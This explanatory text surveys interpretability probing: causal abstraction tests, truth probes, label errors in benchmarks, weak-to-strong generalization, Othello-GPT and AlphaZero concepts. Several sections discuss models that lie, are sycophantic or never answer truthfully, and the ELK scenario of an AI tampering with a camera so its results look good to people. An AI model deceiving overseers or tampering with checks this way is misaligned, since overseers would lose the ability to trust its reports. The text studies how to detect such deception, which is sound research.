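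DAS is a causal abstraction method, which means it tests whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. Researchers choose an intermediate variable in the algorithm and look for a counterpart in the activations. They then swap the counterpart's value between two inputs and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of outputs that match the prediction is the interchange intervention accuracy.

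The counterpart need not be a single neuron. An alignment map, which must be invertible, first converts the activation into new coordinates. The researchers swap some of these coordinates and use the inverse map to return to an ordinary activation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. The theorem assumes the following:

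- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for texts.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption lets the map identify the input from its activation and look up the value of the algorithm's variable. The third lets the inverse map send the swapped coordinates to an activation that produces the required output. The map itself therefore performs the computation that the test was meant to detect in the network, just as a powerful probe can learn a task by itself.

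In practice, the problem also occurs in networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested language models on sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm records the order of the names and uses it to choose between them. With a flexible nonlinear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on models with random weights.

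Restricting the map makes the test informative again. When the researchers allowed only rotations and reflections of the activation space, which are linear, the fit was poor at first and improved as the model learned the task. But this restriction assumes that the model stores the variable linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a causal variable stored nonlinearly in a pretrained large language model. This supports the assumption, although most searches had used linear maps. Testing on new material is also a safeguard. When the training and test sentences had no names in common, the learned map failed on the test set.

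Linear maps don't remove the problem entirely. We can see this by returning to the inert gender neuron and adding a second coordinate that makes the next verb plural when it is positive. A singular masculine subject might have the activation (−1, −0.4), and a singular feminine one (+1, −0.4). Replacing the masculine activation's component along (1, 1)/√2 with the feminine one's moves the masculine activation to (0, 0.6). The verb changes from "is" to "are" because the swap writes a difference in the unused gender coordinate into the coordinate that controls the verb, but the result looks as if the model used gender to choose the verb's number.

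Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature and report that DAS found examples in pretrained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. One way to check for a parasite feature is to split the direction into its parts. In the example, the second coordinate affects the verb but has the same value for both genders, so swapping it alone changes nothing.

### Causal tests of truth probes

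Several studies from 2026 apply these methods to truth. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested the truth probe from *Truth is Universal* on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had told to answer factual questions wrongly. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into features and ranked the features twice, once by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights and once by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to it. Only two features were in the top 16 of both lists.

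The researchers removed features from the activations and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Removing sixteen features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random ones. Removing 54 shared features flipped 27%. The gap was narrower when they ranked features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, at 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones.

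The researchers chose the shared features for their influence on the answer, which partly explains the result of the first comparison. They also selected 16 features by how much each contributed to the probe's actual scores, without considering the model's answers. These flipped 17.6% of answers, more than the 16 shared features did. So the probe's score does depend on features that affect behaviour, and the weakness is mainly in ranking features by the probe's weights alone.

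It is less clear that those features represent truth. In a test on 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy did not improve. Removing features that just make the model more likely to output the word "True" would have the same effect.

Two other studies found no effect from a probe's direction. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a linear probe on Minerva-7B distinguished true from false premises with 77% accuracy. In 25 prompts where the model had suppressed the correct answer, removing the probe's direction never restored it, while removing the direction for the false answer's token restored it in 11. With only 25 prompts, the true success rate of removing the probe's direction could still be as high as about 11%. The model may also have used information about truth along the remaining directions.

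*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a probe that recovered truth perfectly from a reward-trained model that never answered truthfully in contexts involving a rival. Steering along the probe's direction produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials at each of four doses. But the model's truthfulness was already zero, so the experiment could not have detected a decrease.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared general truth directions, which work across many kinds of statement and lie, with narrow ones, which work for only one kind. They steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along each direction and measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to a wrong answer's on 1,024 factual questions. On average, the narrow directions raised this ratio by about 5%, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%.

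Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of narrow ones, and that only the narrow ones influence the output. The test also favoured the narrow directions, because all the questions were factual and many of those directions came from factual data. The general direction had to cover sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user, and the narrow direction for those lies lowered the ratio even more. A general truth probe can therefore be useful for monitoring even if steering along its direction doesn't make the model more truthful.

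## What do wrong labels do to the probe and to its score?

Wrong test labels make an accurate probe look worse than it is, and wrong training labels can teach a probe to repeat the labellers' mistakes. Whether the errors follow a pattern that the probe can read often matters more than how many there are. Random errors in training labels largely cancel out, so a probe can become more accurate than the labels it learned from. But a probe can also learn errors that follow a pattern, and if the test labels contain the same errors, learning them raises its score.

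### Errors in the test labels

Take a balanced yes-no dataset in which each test label has a probability r of being wrong, whatever the text. A probe with a true accuracy of *a* agrees with a label if both are right or both are wrong, so on average

measured accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r

With r = 0.10, a perfect probe scores 90%, and a probe that is right 95% of the time scores 86%. Guessing still scores 50%. Researchers who know r can recover the true accuracy as (measured accuracy − r) / (1 − 2r), which turns the 86% back into 95%. With balanced labels, both formulas also hold for AUROC.

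Random errors in the test labels multiply the difference in accuracy between any two methods by 1 − 2r, so a ten-point lead appears as eight points when r = 0.10. In the 2022 study, CCS's accuracy was about a quarter of the way from that of the models' own answers to that of logistic regression. Random test errors would not change that fraction on average, because they shrink all differences by the same factor.

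The more accurate the probe, the larger the share of its apparent mistakes that are really labelling errors. At r = 0.10, a probe with a true accuracy of 70% disagrees with 34% of the labels and is right in about 21% of those disagreements. A probe with a true accuracy of 95% disagrees with 14% of the labels and is right in about 68% of those disagreements. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports something similar for ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that are difficult to classify. For the five most accurate models, 42% to 48% of the apparent errors were on images the audit had flagged as mislabelled.

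Predictable errors behave differently. Suppose the labellers are wrong about one identifiable tenth of the cases, such as statements that repeat a popular myth, and right about everything else. The table compares this with random errors at the same rate:

| Label errors | Probe | Agreement with labels | Agreement with truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | Follows the truth | 90% | 100% |
| One identifiable tenth | Follows the truth | 90% | 100% |
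| One identifiable tenth | Copies the labellers | 100% | 90% |

The probe that reproduces the labellers' answers gets a perfect score despite being wrong about every myth. If we treated this probe as the ceiling, an unsupervised method that labelled every statement correctly would appear to fall ten points short, entirely because of the labellers' mistakes.

A score above 1 − r, where r is the fraction of labels that are wrong, is a warning sign. If the errors are random, a probe that hasn't seen the test labels cannot be expected to score higher than that. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes a case above this limit. About 10.5% of the labels in RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned documents sorted by type, are wrong, yet a published model scores 98.8%. If the test set has the same error rate, the model must reproduce at least 89% of the wrong labels, and its true accuracy can't exceed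 90.7%. It may have learned the labellers' habits or memorized specific pages, since about 35% of the test pages have a near-duplicate in the training data.

### What audits have found

Error rates of a few per cent are normal in test sets. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites earlier estimates of at least 3.3% on average across ten standard test sets and 6.49% for MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Its own audit removed 5.3% of 69,168 questions from Arabic benchmarks, and the share removed ranged from 0.6% to 18.2% depending on the benchmark.

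Errors also spread, because researchers often build new benchmarks from old ones. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traces some wrong labels to errors carried over unchanged from source datasets. One reward model (a model trained to score other models' answers) agreed with 78% of the wrong labels the audit detected, compared with 38% for similar models. Land suggests that this model was trained on the benchmark data or tuned too closely to it.

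Wrong labels do not always distort a score much. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people chose the better of two replies from an assistant. The audit checked 450 suspicious pairs out of 8,552 in the test set, and another AI model confirmed 191 errors. Repairing the test set raised one reward model's accuracy by only 0.7 points. The audit may have missed many errors in the pairs it didn't check, and some of the 191 may be reasonable disagreements, since preferences are partly a matter of taste.

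The effect is much larger on hard questions, where human answers are least reliable. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited physicists to review 250 questions on which automatic graders had rejected GPT-5.6-Sol's answers. Only 12 rejections were due to the model's mistakes. In 143 cases the question or the reference answer was faulty, and in the other 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer, for example because the model wrote a formula in an equivalent form. One reference answer was −√2 for a ratio of two non-negative quantities, where the model had given the correct value, 2 − √2.

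Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *TheoPhysEval* with experts' own unpublished problems. GPT-6-Astra got 49 of 50 research calculations in theoretical physics right. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but they and the experts later found subtle errors in the original solutions. In each case, the model's answer agreed with the corrected solution.

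Suppose someone had trained a probe on a model's activations to predict whether such an answer was correct. On these problems, a perfect probe would have output "correct" and been scored as wrong under the original answer key. The lower score would come from errors in the key, not from missing information in the activations. A researcher who didn't check the key could easily conclude that the model doesn't represent correctness on hard physics problems.

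Audits can be biased in the model's favour, because most of them look for errors only where models disagree with the answer key, and so miss cases where a model gives the same wrong answer as the key. Ansari and colleagues report that GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after their audit. But they removed 86 of the 202 questions, all from those where the graders had rejected the model's answers. The average number of correct answers fell from about 96 to 91, so the rise in accuracy came entirely from having fewer questions.

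Their audit of CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter physics, is better evidence because they reviewed every question regardless of the model's answer. They found faults in 30, repaired 29 of those and removed one. The same model's accuracy then rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) used a panel of models to find suspicious labels in a test of identifying a word's meaning in a sentence, but left the decisions to human experts. On the 211 items whose labels changed, GPT-5.5 gained 190 points and lost 5. To correct a probe's score fairly, researchers would also need to recheck a random sample of examples where the probe and the label agree.

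### Errors in the training labels

Random errors in the training labels make learning slower but do not change what an ideal learner would conclude. Let q be the probability that a statement with a given activation is true, and let r again be the probability that its label is wrong. The label is "true" with probability

r + (1 − 2r)q

Suppose the correct label is "true" with probability q, and each label is flipped with probability r. If r is below 0.5, the training label is more likely to be "true" than "false" exactly when q is above 0.5. For example, with q = 0.8 and r = 0.3, the training label is "true" 62% of the time, so the best prediction is still "true". A probe that learns to predict the more likely label will be right in many cases where its training label was wrong.

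The mean difference, the simplest linear probe, shows the cost. Random errors mix the two classes. With balanced classes, the average activation of the examples labelled "true" is (1 − r)μ₁ + rμ₀, and that of the examples labelled "false" is rμ₁ + (1 − r)μ₀. Their difference is

(1 − 2r)(μ₁ − μ₀)

When some labels are wrong, the difference between class means points in the same direction as it would with correct labels, but it is shorter, so chance variation in the sample affects it more. If a fraction r of the labels is wrong, the probe needs roughly 1/(1 − 2r)² times as many labels to find the direction equally well, which is about 1.6 times as many for r = 0.10 and about six times as many for r = 0.30. A probe with more coordinates than examples may also memorise the wrong labels, unless a penalty on large weights prevents it.

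The argument still holds when some texts are harder to label than others, as long as the labels are right more often than wrong for every kind of text the probe can distinguish. An overall error rate of 10% could come from random mistakes on 20% of the labels in one half of the data, which would leave the ideal rule unchanged. It could also come from labellers being wrong about every myth in the earlier example. In that case, the ideal rule for predicting the labels repeats the labellers' mistakes, and more data only makes the probe better at repeating them.

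### Students that outperform their teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested how much a strong model can learn from a weak one's mistaken labels. (Burns also led the 2022 study of CCS.) They trained a small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. They also trained the larger model on correct labels and called the result its "strong ceiling performance". They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

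PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would if trained on correct labels. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model. When the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

Most of these experiments changed the strong model's weights, but some used linear probes on frozen activations. One used AlexNet, an early image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to label 40,000 images. A linear probe trained on a stronger vision model's activations with those labels reached 64.2% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 74.9% with correct labels, so the PGR was 0.42. The stronger model had never trained on image labels, so its useful features must have come from the images themselves.

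Another probe experiment separates random from predictable errors. The teacher was a linear probe that could see only some coordinates of a language model's activations, while the student could see all of them. The student could therefore copy the teacher exactly by ignoring the extra coordinates. Burns and colleagues compared three kinds of training label on a set of science questions:

- **The teacher's own answers.** The student hardly improved on the teacher, and it agreed with the teacher much more often than the teacher was right.
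- **Correct labels with random flips**, matched to the teacher's accuracy. The student became substantially more accurate than its labels.
- **A teacher's answers with added random flips.** The student recovered most of the accuracy that the flips had removed, but it did not do much better than the teacher.

The student had filtered out the random errors and kept the predictable ones. A simpler test added the weak model's label to every prompt, which made that model's errors trivial to copy. Average PGR then fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

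Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact formula for a setting close to this one. A student fits a linear function of fixed features to the teacher's labels, with unlimited data and squared error as the measure of success. The teacher's error e splits into a part e∥ that the student can reproduce and a part e⊥ that it can't:

teacher's error = ‖e∥‖² + ‖e⊥‖²

student's error = A + ‖e∥‖²

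Here A is the error the student would have with correct labels. The student has a lower error than its teacher if ‖e⊥‖² is larger than A. In one of the paper's examples, two pairs of teachers both have an average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one pair and 6 with the other. Even a systematic error does no harm here if it is too complicated for the student to express. A nonlinear probe can express more, so it may reproduce mistakes that a linear probe filters out.

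Label accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how much a student will gain. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained Qwen-14B on labels from GPT-2. These labels were 64.7% accurate on science questions and 64.9% accurate on yes-no reading questions, but Qwen reached 77.9% on the science questions and only 65.9% on the reading questions. With correct labels, it scored about 90% or more on both, so it was capable of much better answers to the reading questions.

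The usual explanation for such gains is that the labels help select a feature the strong model already has. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that this can happen in a simplified two-layer network. The strong network starts with a subspace of s dimensions that contains the relevant direction, and training on the weak labels has to find the direction within it. The number of examples needed grows roughly as s^1.5 and does not depend on the much larger dimension of the input. The theorem assumes that nearly all the training inputs lie in the subspace, so it does not show that large language models learn this way.

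Fine-tuning a model on labels that are sometimes wrong can make correct answers easier for a probe to read. Burns and colleagues trained linear probes on correct labels. The probes averaged 72% accuracy on the original model's activations and 78% after the model was fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning the full model on correct labels gave 82%, so fine-tuning on weak labels first closed 60% of the gap between the probe and full fine-tuning.

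### Labels made by the model itself

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* does without outside labels. Its method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels with a high value of

U = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

The sum is large if the model can predict each label yᵢ for a text xᵢ from the other examples, and α sets the sum's weight. ICM typically starts with eight random labels. It then repeatedly chooses an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions, such as two different answers to the same mathematics problem both being labelled correct. It keeps changes that raise U and occasionally accepts one that lowers U, so that it doesn't get stuck early.

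The researchers then trained Llama models on the resulting labels. The tasks were to recognise true answers to questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), recognise correct solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies (Alpaca), and tell which of two blog posts a man had written. Test accuracy was as follows, in per cent:

| Task | Reference labels | Crowdworkers' labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM labels |
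|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | – | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| GSM8K | 78.1 | – | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Alpaca | – | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Author's gender | 80.5 | – | 77.0 | 79.7 |

ICM came within about one point of training on the reference labels in all three comparisons. On Alpaca it beat training on human labels, but each of those labels came from one person, while each test label was the majority vote of four people. ICM therefore predicted the majority vote better than a model trained on single opinions did, but this doesn't show that it judges replies better than people can.

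ICM's labels also did better than equally accurate labels with random errors. This seems to conflict with the finding that random errors are the easiest to filter out. But the labelled examples in this comparison were in the model's prompt, which held at most a few hundred (160 for Alpaca), so random errors had less chance to cancel out. ICM's errors also fit how the model already represents the task, so they may do little harm.

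ICM can only find concepts that are already prominent in the model. When the researchers arbitrarily defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, it did no better than guessing. Canavan and colleagues warn that failures of unsupervised methods could go unnoticed on real tasks without correct labels.

The blog posts show how badly human labels can misrepresent a capable model. The true labels came from the bloggers' descriptions of themselves, and five human annotators were right on only 60% of the test examples. If a probe were right 80% of the time and its errors were independent of theirs, it would agree with the annotators on 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of examples, so their labels would make it look barely better than guessing.

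## Can the choice of labels hide or create a representation?

Yes, because labels can all be correct and still group examples differently than the model does. A linear probe may then miss something the model represents clearly, or sort examples into categories the model doesn't use. Correcting mistaken labels, the subject of the previous section, would not solve this problem.

### One board, two sets of labels

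In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network learned to predict the next move from lists of moves such as "E3", without seeing the rules or the board. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed all games that began with one particular move out of the four possible openings.

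The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. At the best layer, the error rates were as follows, in per cent:

| Probe | Network with random weights | Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7 | 20.4 |
| MLP | 25.4 | 1.7 |

The MLP hardly helped on the random network, so it was not simply computing the board from the moves itself. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was "nonlinear in an essential way".

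They also tested whether the network uses this representation of the board. They adjusted the activations until the MLP probe read a different disc on one square, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. The average number of errors (illegal moves predicted plus legal moves missed) was 0.12, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The edits worked even for boards that can't arise in legal play.

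In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same network but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the current player or the opponent, instead of by colour. With these labels, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy at its best layer. With the colour labels, a linear probe reached 75.0% and an MLP reached 98.7%.

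The colour labels defeat a linear probe because they are an XOR of the new labels with whose turn it is. Let m be +1 for the current player's disc and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's:

| m | t | m × t | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | black |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | white |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | white |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | black |

As in the earlier XOR example, logistic regression learns nothing about colour from m and t if the four cases are equally common, although it can tell empty squares from occupied ones. About 53% of the squares in the data were empty, so a probe that recognised those perfectly and guessed the colour of the rest would be right 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.5 = 76.5% of the time. The two studies' linear probes scored 79.6% and 75.0% with colour labels, so most of their accuracy probably came from recognising empty squares.

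The causal test could not have exposed the problem with the colour labels, because at any given move, turning a black disc white is the same change as giving it to the other player. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding a fixed direction to the activations, which left 0.10 errors on average, about as few as the MLP-guided edits did. Better evidence for the new labels is that the same linear probe works on both players' turns, and that some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's.

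The new labels don't describe everything the network does either. A linear probe can also read which discs the latest move flipped. In the second half of the game, the network often computes the legal moves before the layer where probes can read the whole board. It may use simpler features there, such as whether an empty square is surrounded.

Sometimes two descriptions of the same representation are equally reasonable. Nanda and colleagues imagine a physics model with a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects, the quantity used in Newton's law of gravity. The neuron represents squared distance linearly and distance nonlinearly. If distances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a linear probe on this neuron explains all of the variance in squared distance but only 94% of the variance in distance, and this difference comes from the choice of target.

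### Statements that are neither true nor false

A yes-no truth probe has to place every statement on one side of its boundary, including statements about things that don't exist. Training may not determine which side. Suppose one coordinate, "truth", is +1 for true statements, −1 for false ones and 0 for statements about invented cities. Another, "real", is 1 for real cities and 0 for invented ones. If every training statement is about a real city, the score

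2 × truth + c × (real − 1)

classifies the training data perfectly for any value of c, because the last term is always zero. For an invented city the score is −c, so the answer is "false" if c is positive and "true" if c is negative. The answer reflects an accident of training, and the model need not have any opinion on the statement.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) tested this on 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Statements in the third class, "neither", contained generated names that look plausible but refer to nothing, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

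The yes-no probes could also abstain. Conformal prediction turned each score into a set of plausible labels, and a statement counted as "neither" unless its set contained exactly one label. Abstaining rarely helped with invented cities. In Gemma-2-9B, a mean-difference probe classified 90% of true and 91% of false city statements correctly, but it classified 66% of invented-city statements as false and 7% as true. In the chat version, the probe classified 79% of invented-city statements as true.

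Prompting some models worked better than probing them. In a multiple-choice prompt, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct picked the third option for 71% of statements about invented cities and almost never for statements about real ones. The mean-difference probe on the same model classified only 3% of the statements about invented cities as "neither". The probe's labels left out a distinction that the model could express in its output.

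A linear probe can learn the distinction if it gets labels for it. The table compares a two-class linear probe that can abstain with a three-class one, both reading the last token. The measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, and the ranges cover the different models:

| Statements | Two classes, with abstention | Three classes |
|---|---|---|
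| City locations | 0.62–0.84 | 0.95–0.99 |
| Uses of medicines | 0.51–0.63 | 0.74–0.85 |
| Word meanings | 0.38–0.44 | 0.84–0.92 |

Only the three-class probe was trained on examples of "neither", so the comparison favours it. It may also have learned to detect strange strings of letters, since every "neither" statement contains made-up words. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that these statements are only stand-ins for facts a model hasn't learned. Obscure real cities would be a better test, but researchers rarely know which facts those are.

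They also conclude that truth and falsehood are not opposites in the models, because the direction that picks out true statements is not the reverse of the one that picks out false statements. But adding a third class can produce this result even when truth and falsehood are exact opposites. If true statements are at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and "neither" at (0, 1), the average of the true statements minus the average of the other two classes is (1.5, −0.5). The same calculation for false statements gives (−1.5, −0.5). The cosine similarity between these directions is −0.8 rather than −1, because both also point away from "neither".

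A direction found with only two classes can also influence the output. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad steered the models and measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct word than that of a random word. The effect was 0.44 standard deviations for their best three-class method, 0.41 for the two-class method from *Truth is Universal*, and 0.16 for the mean difference.

A single "neither" label also mixes different situations:

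- **The subject doesn't exist**, as with Staakess. No fact could settle the statement.
- **The model doesn't know.** "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that had never encountered Bissau would have no basis for saying so. The human label is correct and still doesn't describe the model's state.
- **The statement is a value judgement**, such as how the law should treat gun ownership. People disagree about whether such claims can be true at all, so any label depends partly on a philosophical position.

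The experiments covered only the first. Canavan and colleagues gave value judgements a target of 0.5, which makes them look the same as statements the model is unsure about.

### Concepts that people have no word for

AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that plays chess better than any human, learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its neural network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and a search explores possible continuations. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2021) probed the network for human chess concepts. Chess programs contain formulas for many of these, such as how freely the pieces can move, so the researchers could label positions automatically. They trained sparse linear probes, which use only a few coordinates, at every block of the network and at many stages of its training.

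The probes could predict many of the concepts more accurately from the activations than from the raw board, which suggests that the network computes relevant information. The network also learned the concepts in a similar order in a second training run. Early in training, the value of the pieces on the board was the main predictor of the network's evaluations, and king safety and mobility became important only later.

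But the probes usually reconstructed the human concepts incompletely. The network might compute a human concept imprecisely, or a slightly different concept precisely. We can't tell these cases apart from a probe's error, because it measures only the distance from the human formula.

Researchers also can't train a supervised probe to detect a concept that nobody has defined, because they need a definition to label each training position. In principle, they could try arbitrary labels, but even 100 positions have 2¹⁰⁰ possible yes-no labellings.

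Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, let AlphaZero's own choices take the place of human labels. For a given position, they took the line of play that the search preferred and a worse line that it rejected. They then looked for a direction v along which the preferred line scores at least as high at every step t:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for all t

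Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations in the preferred and rejected lines, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's coordinates. Minimising it favours directions that use few coordinates. As written, v = 0 also satisfies the constraints, so a working version has to require a positive gap. They also reversed the inequality to find what AlphaZero avoided.

Most directions found this way are useless, so the researchers filtered them in two steps:

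1. **Can another network learn it?** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that usually chose different moves in positions showing the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
2. **Is it new to humans?** They measured how well the main directions of variation in human games could reconstruct v, and did the same for AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1%.

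Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters. The second filter is an imperfect test of novelty, because players may know an idea but rarely use it.

Four top grandmasters then tried to learn the concepts. Each first solved puzzles illustrating three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

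| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The grandmasters' total rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. In one puzzle, AlphaZero placed a bishop where it would provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, which made a queen sacrifice possible later. The grandmaster, who had chosen a more natural bishop move, called the idea "clever".

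All four grandmasters improved, but the evidence is limited. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group studied ordinary AlphaZero games, so the grandmasters may have learned AlphaZero's general style or just become used to the format. The experiment with the student network had such a control, and training on a concept's positions helped much more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in another puzzle on the same concept afterwards.

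### What label-free methods can add

Label-free methods can suggest categories that no researcher would have thought to test, and they can also recover known ones. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models on Othello and matched their representations to the board without supervision, with up to 99% accuracy.

However, finding a direction without human labels doesn't show that it is one of the model's own concepts. Schut and colleagues assumed that concepts are linear and kept only those that another network could learn. Sparse autoencoders make different assumptions, but Barez and colleagues list problems with them too: duplicated features, features that split or absorb one another, and features that change with the random starting point. If two training runs divide the same activations in different ways, they can't both have found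 the model's only natural categories.

People also have to interpret what these methods find, which reintroduces human vocabulary. Schut and colleagues related their new concepts to familiar ones such as space and king safety. Natural language autoencoders put activations into ordinary words from the start, so they may describe a concept poorly if it has no name.

AlphaZero plays chess so well that researchers can reasonably treat its moves as correct, even when grandmasters don't understand them. Many other subjects lack such a check. If a language model had an unfamiliar concept that bore on a disputed moral or political question, for example, researchers would have no comparable way to tell whether it was an insight or a mistake.

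### A human vocabulary as a choice of scope

One could object that a probe is supposed to answer a human question. Someone who monitors a model for false statements wants to know whether the statements are false in the ordinary sense, and the model's own categories matter only if they help with that. On this view, the colour probe on Othello-GPT succeeded because it correctly showed that a linear probe with those labels can't read colour, which an engineer planning to use such a probe would need to know.

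This is a good defence of human labels for monitoring. It doesn't justify concluding that the network represents the board nonlinearly, or that 75% is the most a linear probe can recover about it. Those are claims about the network, but they turned out to depend on the labels.

Finding the model's categories can help even someone who only wants to read out human ones. To read disc colours from Othello-GPT, an engineer can use the linear probe for the current player's discs and swap its two outputs whenever it is white's turn. This method is 99.6% accurate and needs no extra information except whose turn it is.

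## Does a probe trained on human labels report what the model believes?

A probe trained on human labels may not report what the model believes. On questions people can label reliably, the true answer is the same as the answer a person would give, so a good score doesn't show which of the two the probe has learned. The probe could also have learned the model's own belief, though researchers disagree about what would count as a belief.

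### Two reporters with the same training score

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video from a tampered camera, the AI must also predict the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore imagine training a "reporter" to answer questions about the vault from the AI's internal state, and a supervised probe is a very simple version of such a reporter.

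Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in training:

- **The direct translator** converts the AI's own picture of the situation into human terms and answers from that.
- **The human simulator** works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that answer.

Their answers to "Is the diamond in the vault?" might be as follows:

| Stage | What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
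|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Nothing | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Training | A thief takes the diamond in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| Training | A thief takes the diamond and tapes a photo of it over the camera | An obvious photo | No | No |
| Later | A thief takes the diamond and feeds the camera a perfect fake | The diamond | No | Yes |
| Later | The diamond is safe, but a thief fakes a video of a robbery | An empty pedestal | Yes | No |

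The reporters agree on every training case, so they have the same loss, and more labels of this kind won't separate them. Labels for the later cases would favor the human simulator, because people would get them wrong and the simulator would copy their mistakes.

A linear probe has the same problem. If human opinion stands out more in the activations than truth does, and people are right about every training statement, a mean-difference probe will mostly follow human opinion, like the earlier probe that followed the fame of a city. Researchers could correct that probe by collecting better examples, but to correct this one they would need examples that people would label wrongly.

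Language models learn to predict text that people write, so they may already represent what people would say. A linear probe could read that representation, even though the probe is too simple to simulate a person's reasoning by itself.

Adding a penalty or reward to the training loss doesn't easily solve the problem for more complex reporters. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the AI's internal state. A human simulator can get this reward without using what the AI knows, by treating the internal state as a source of random numbers for picking one of the situations a person would consider possible.

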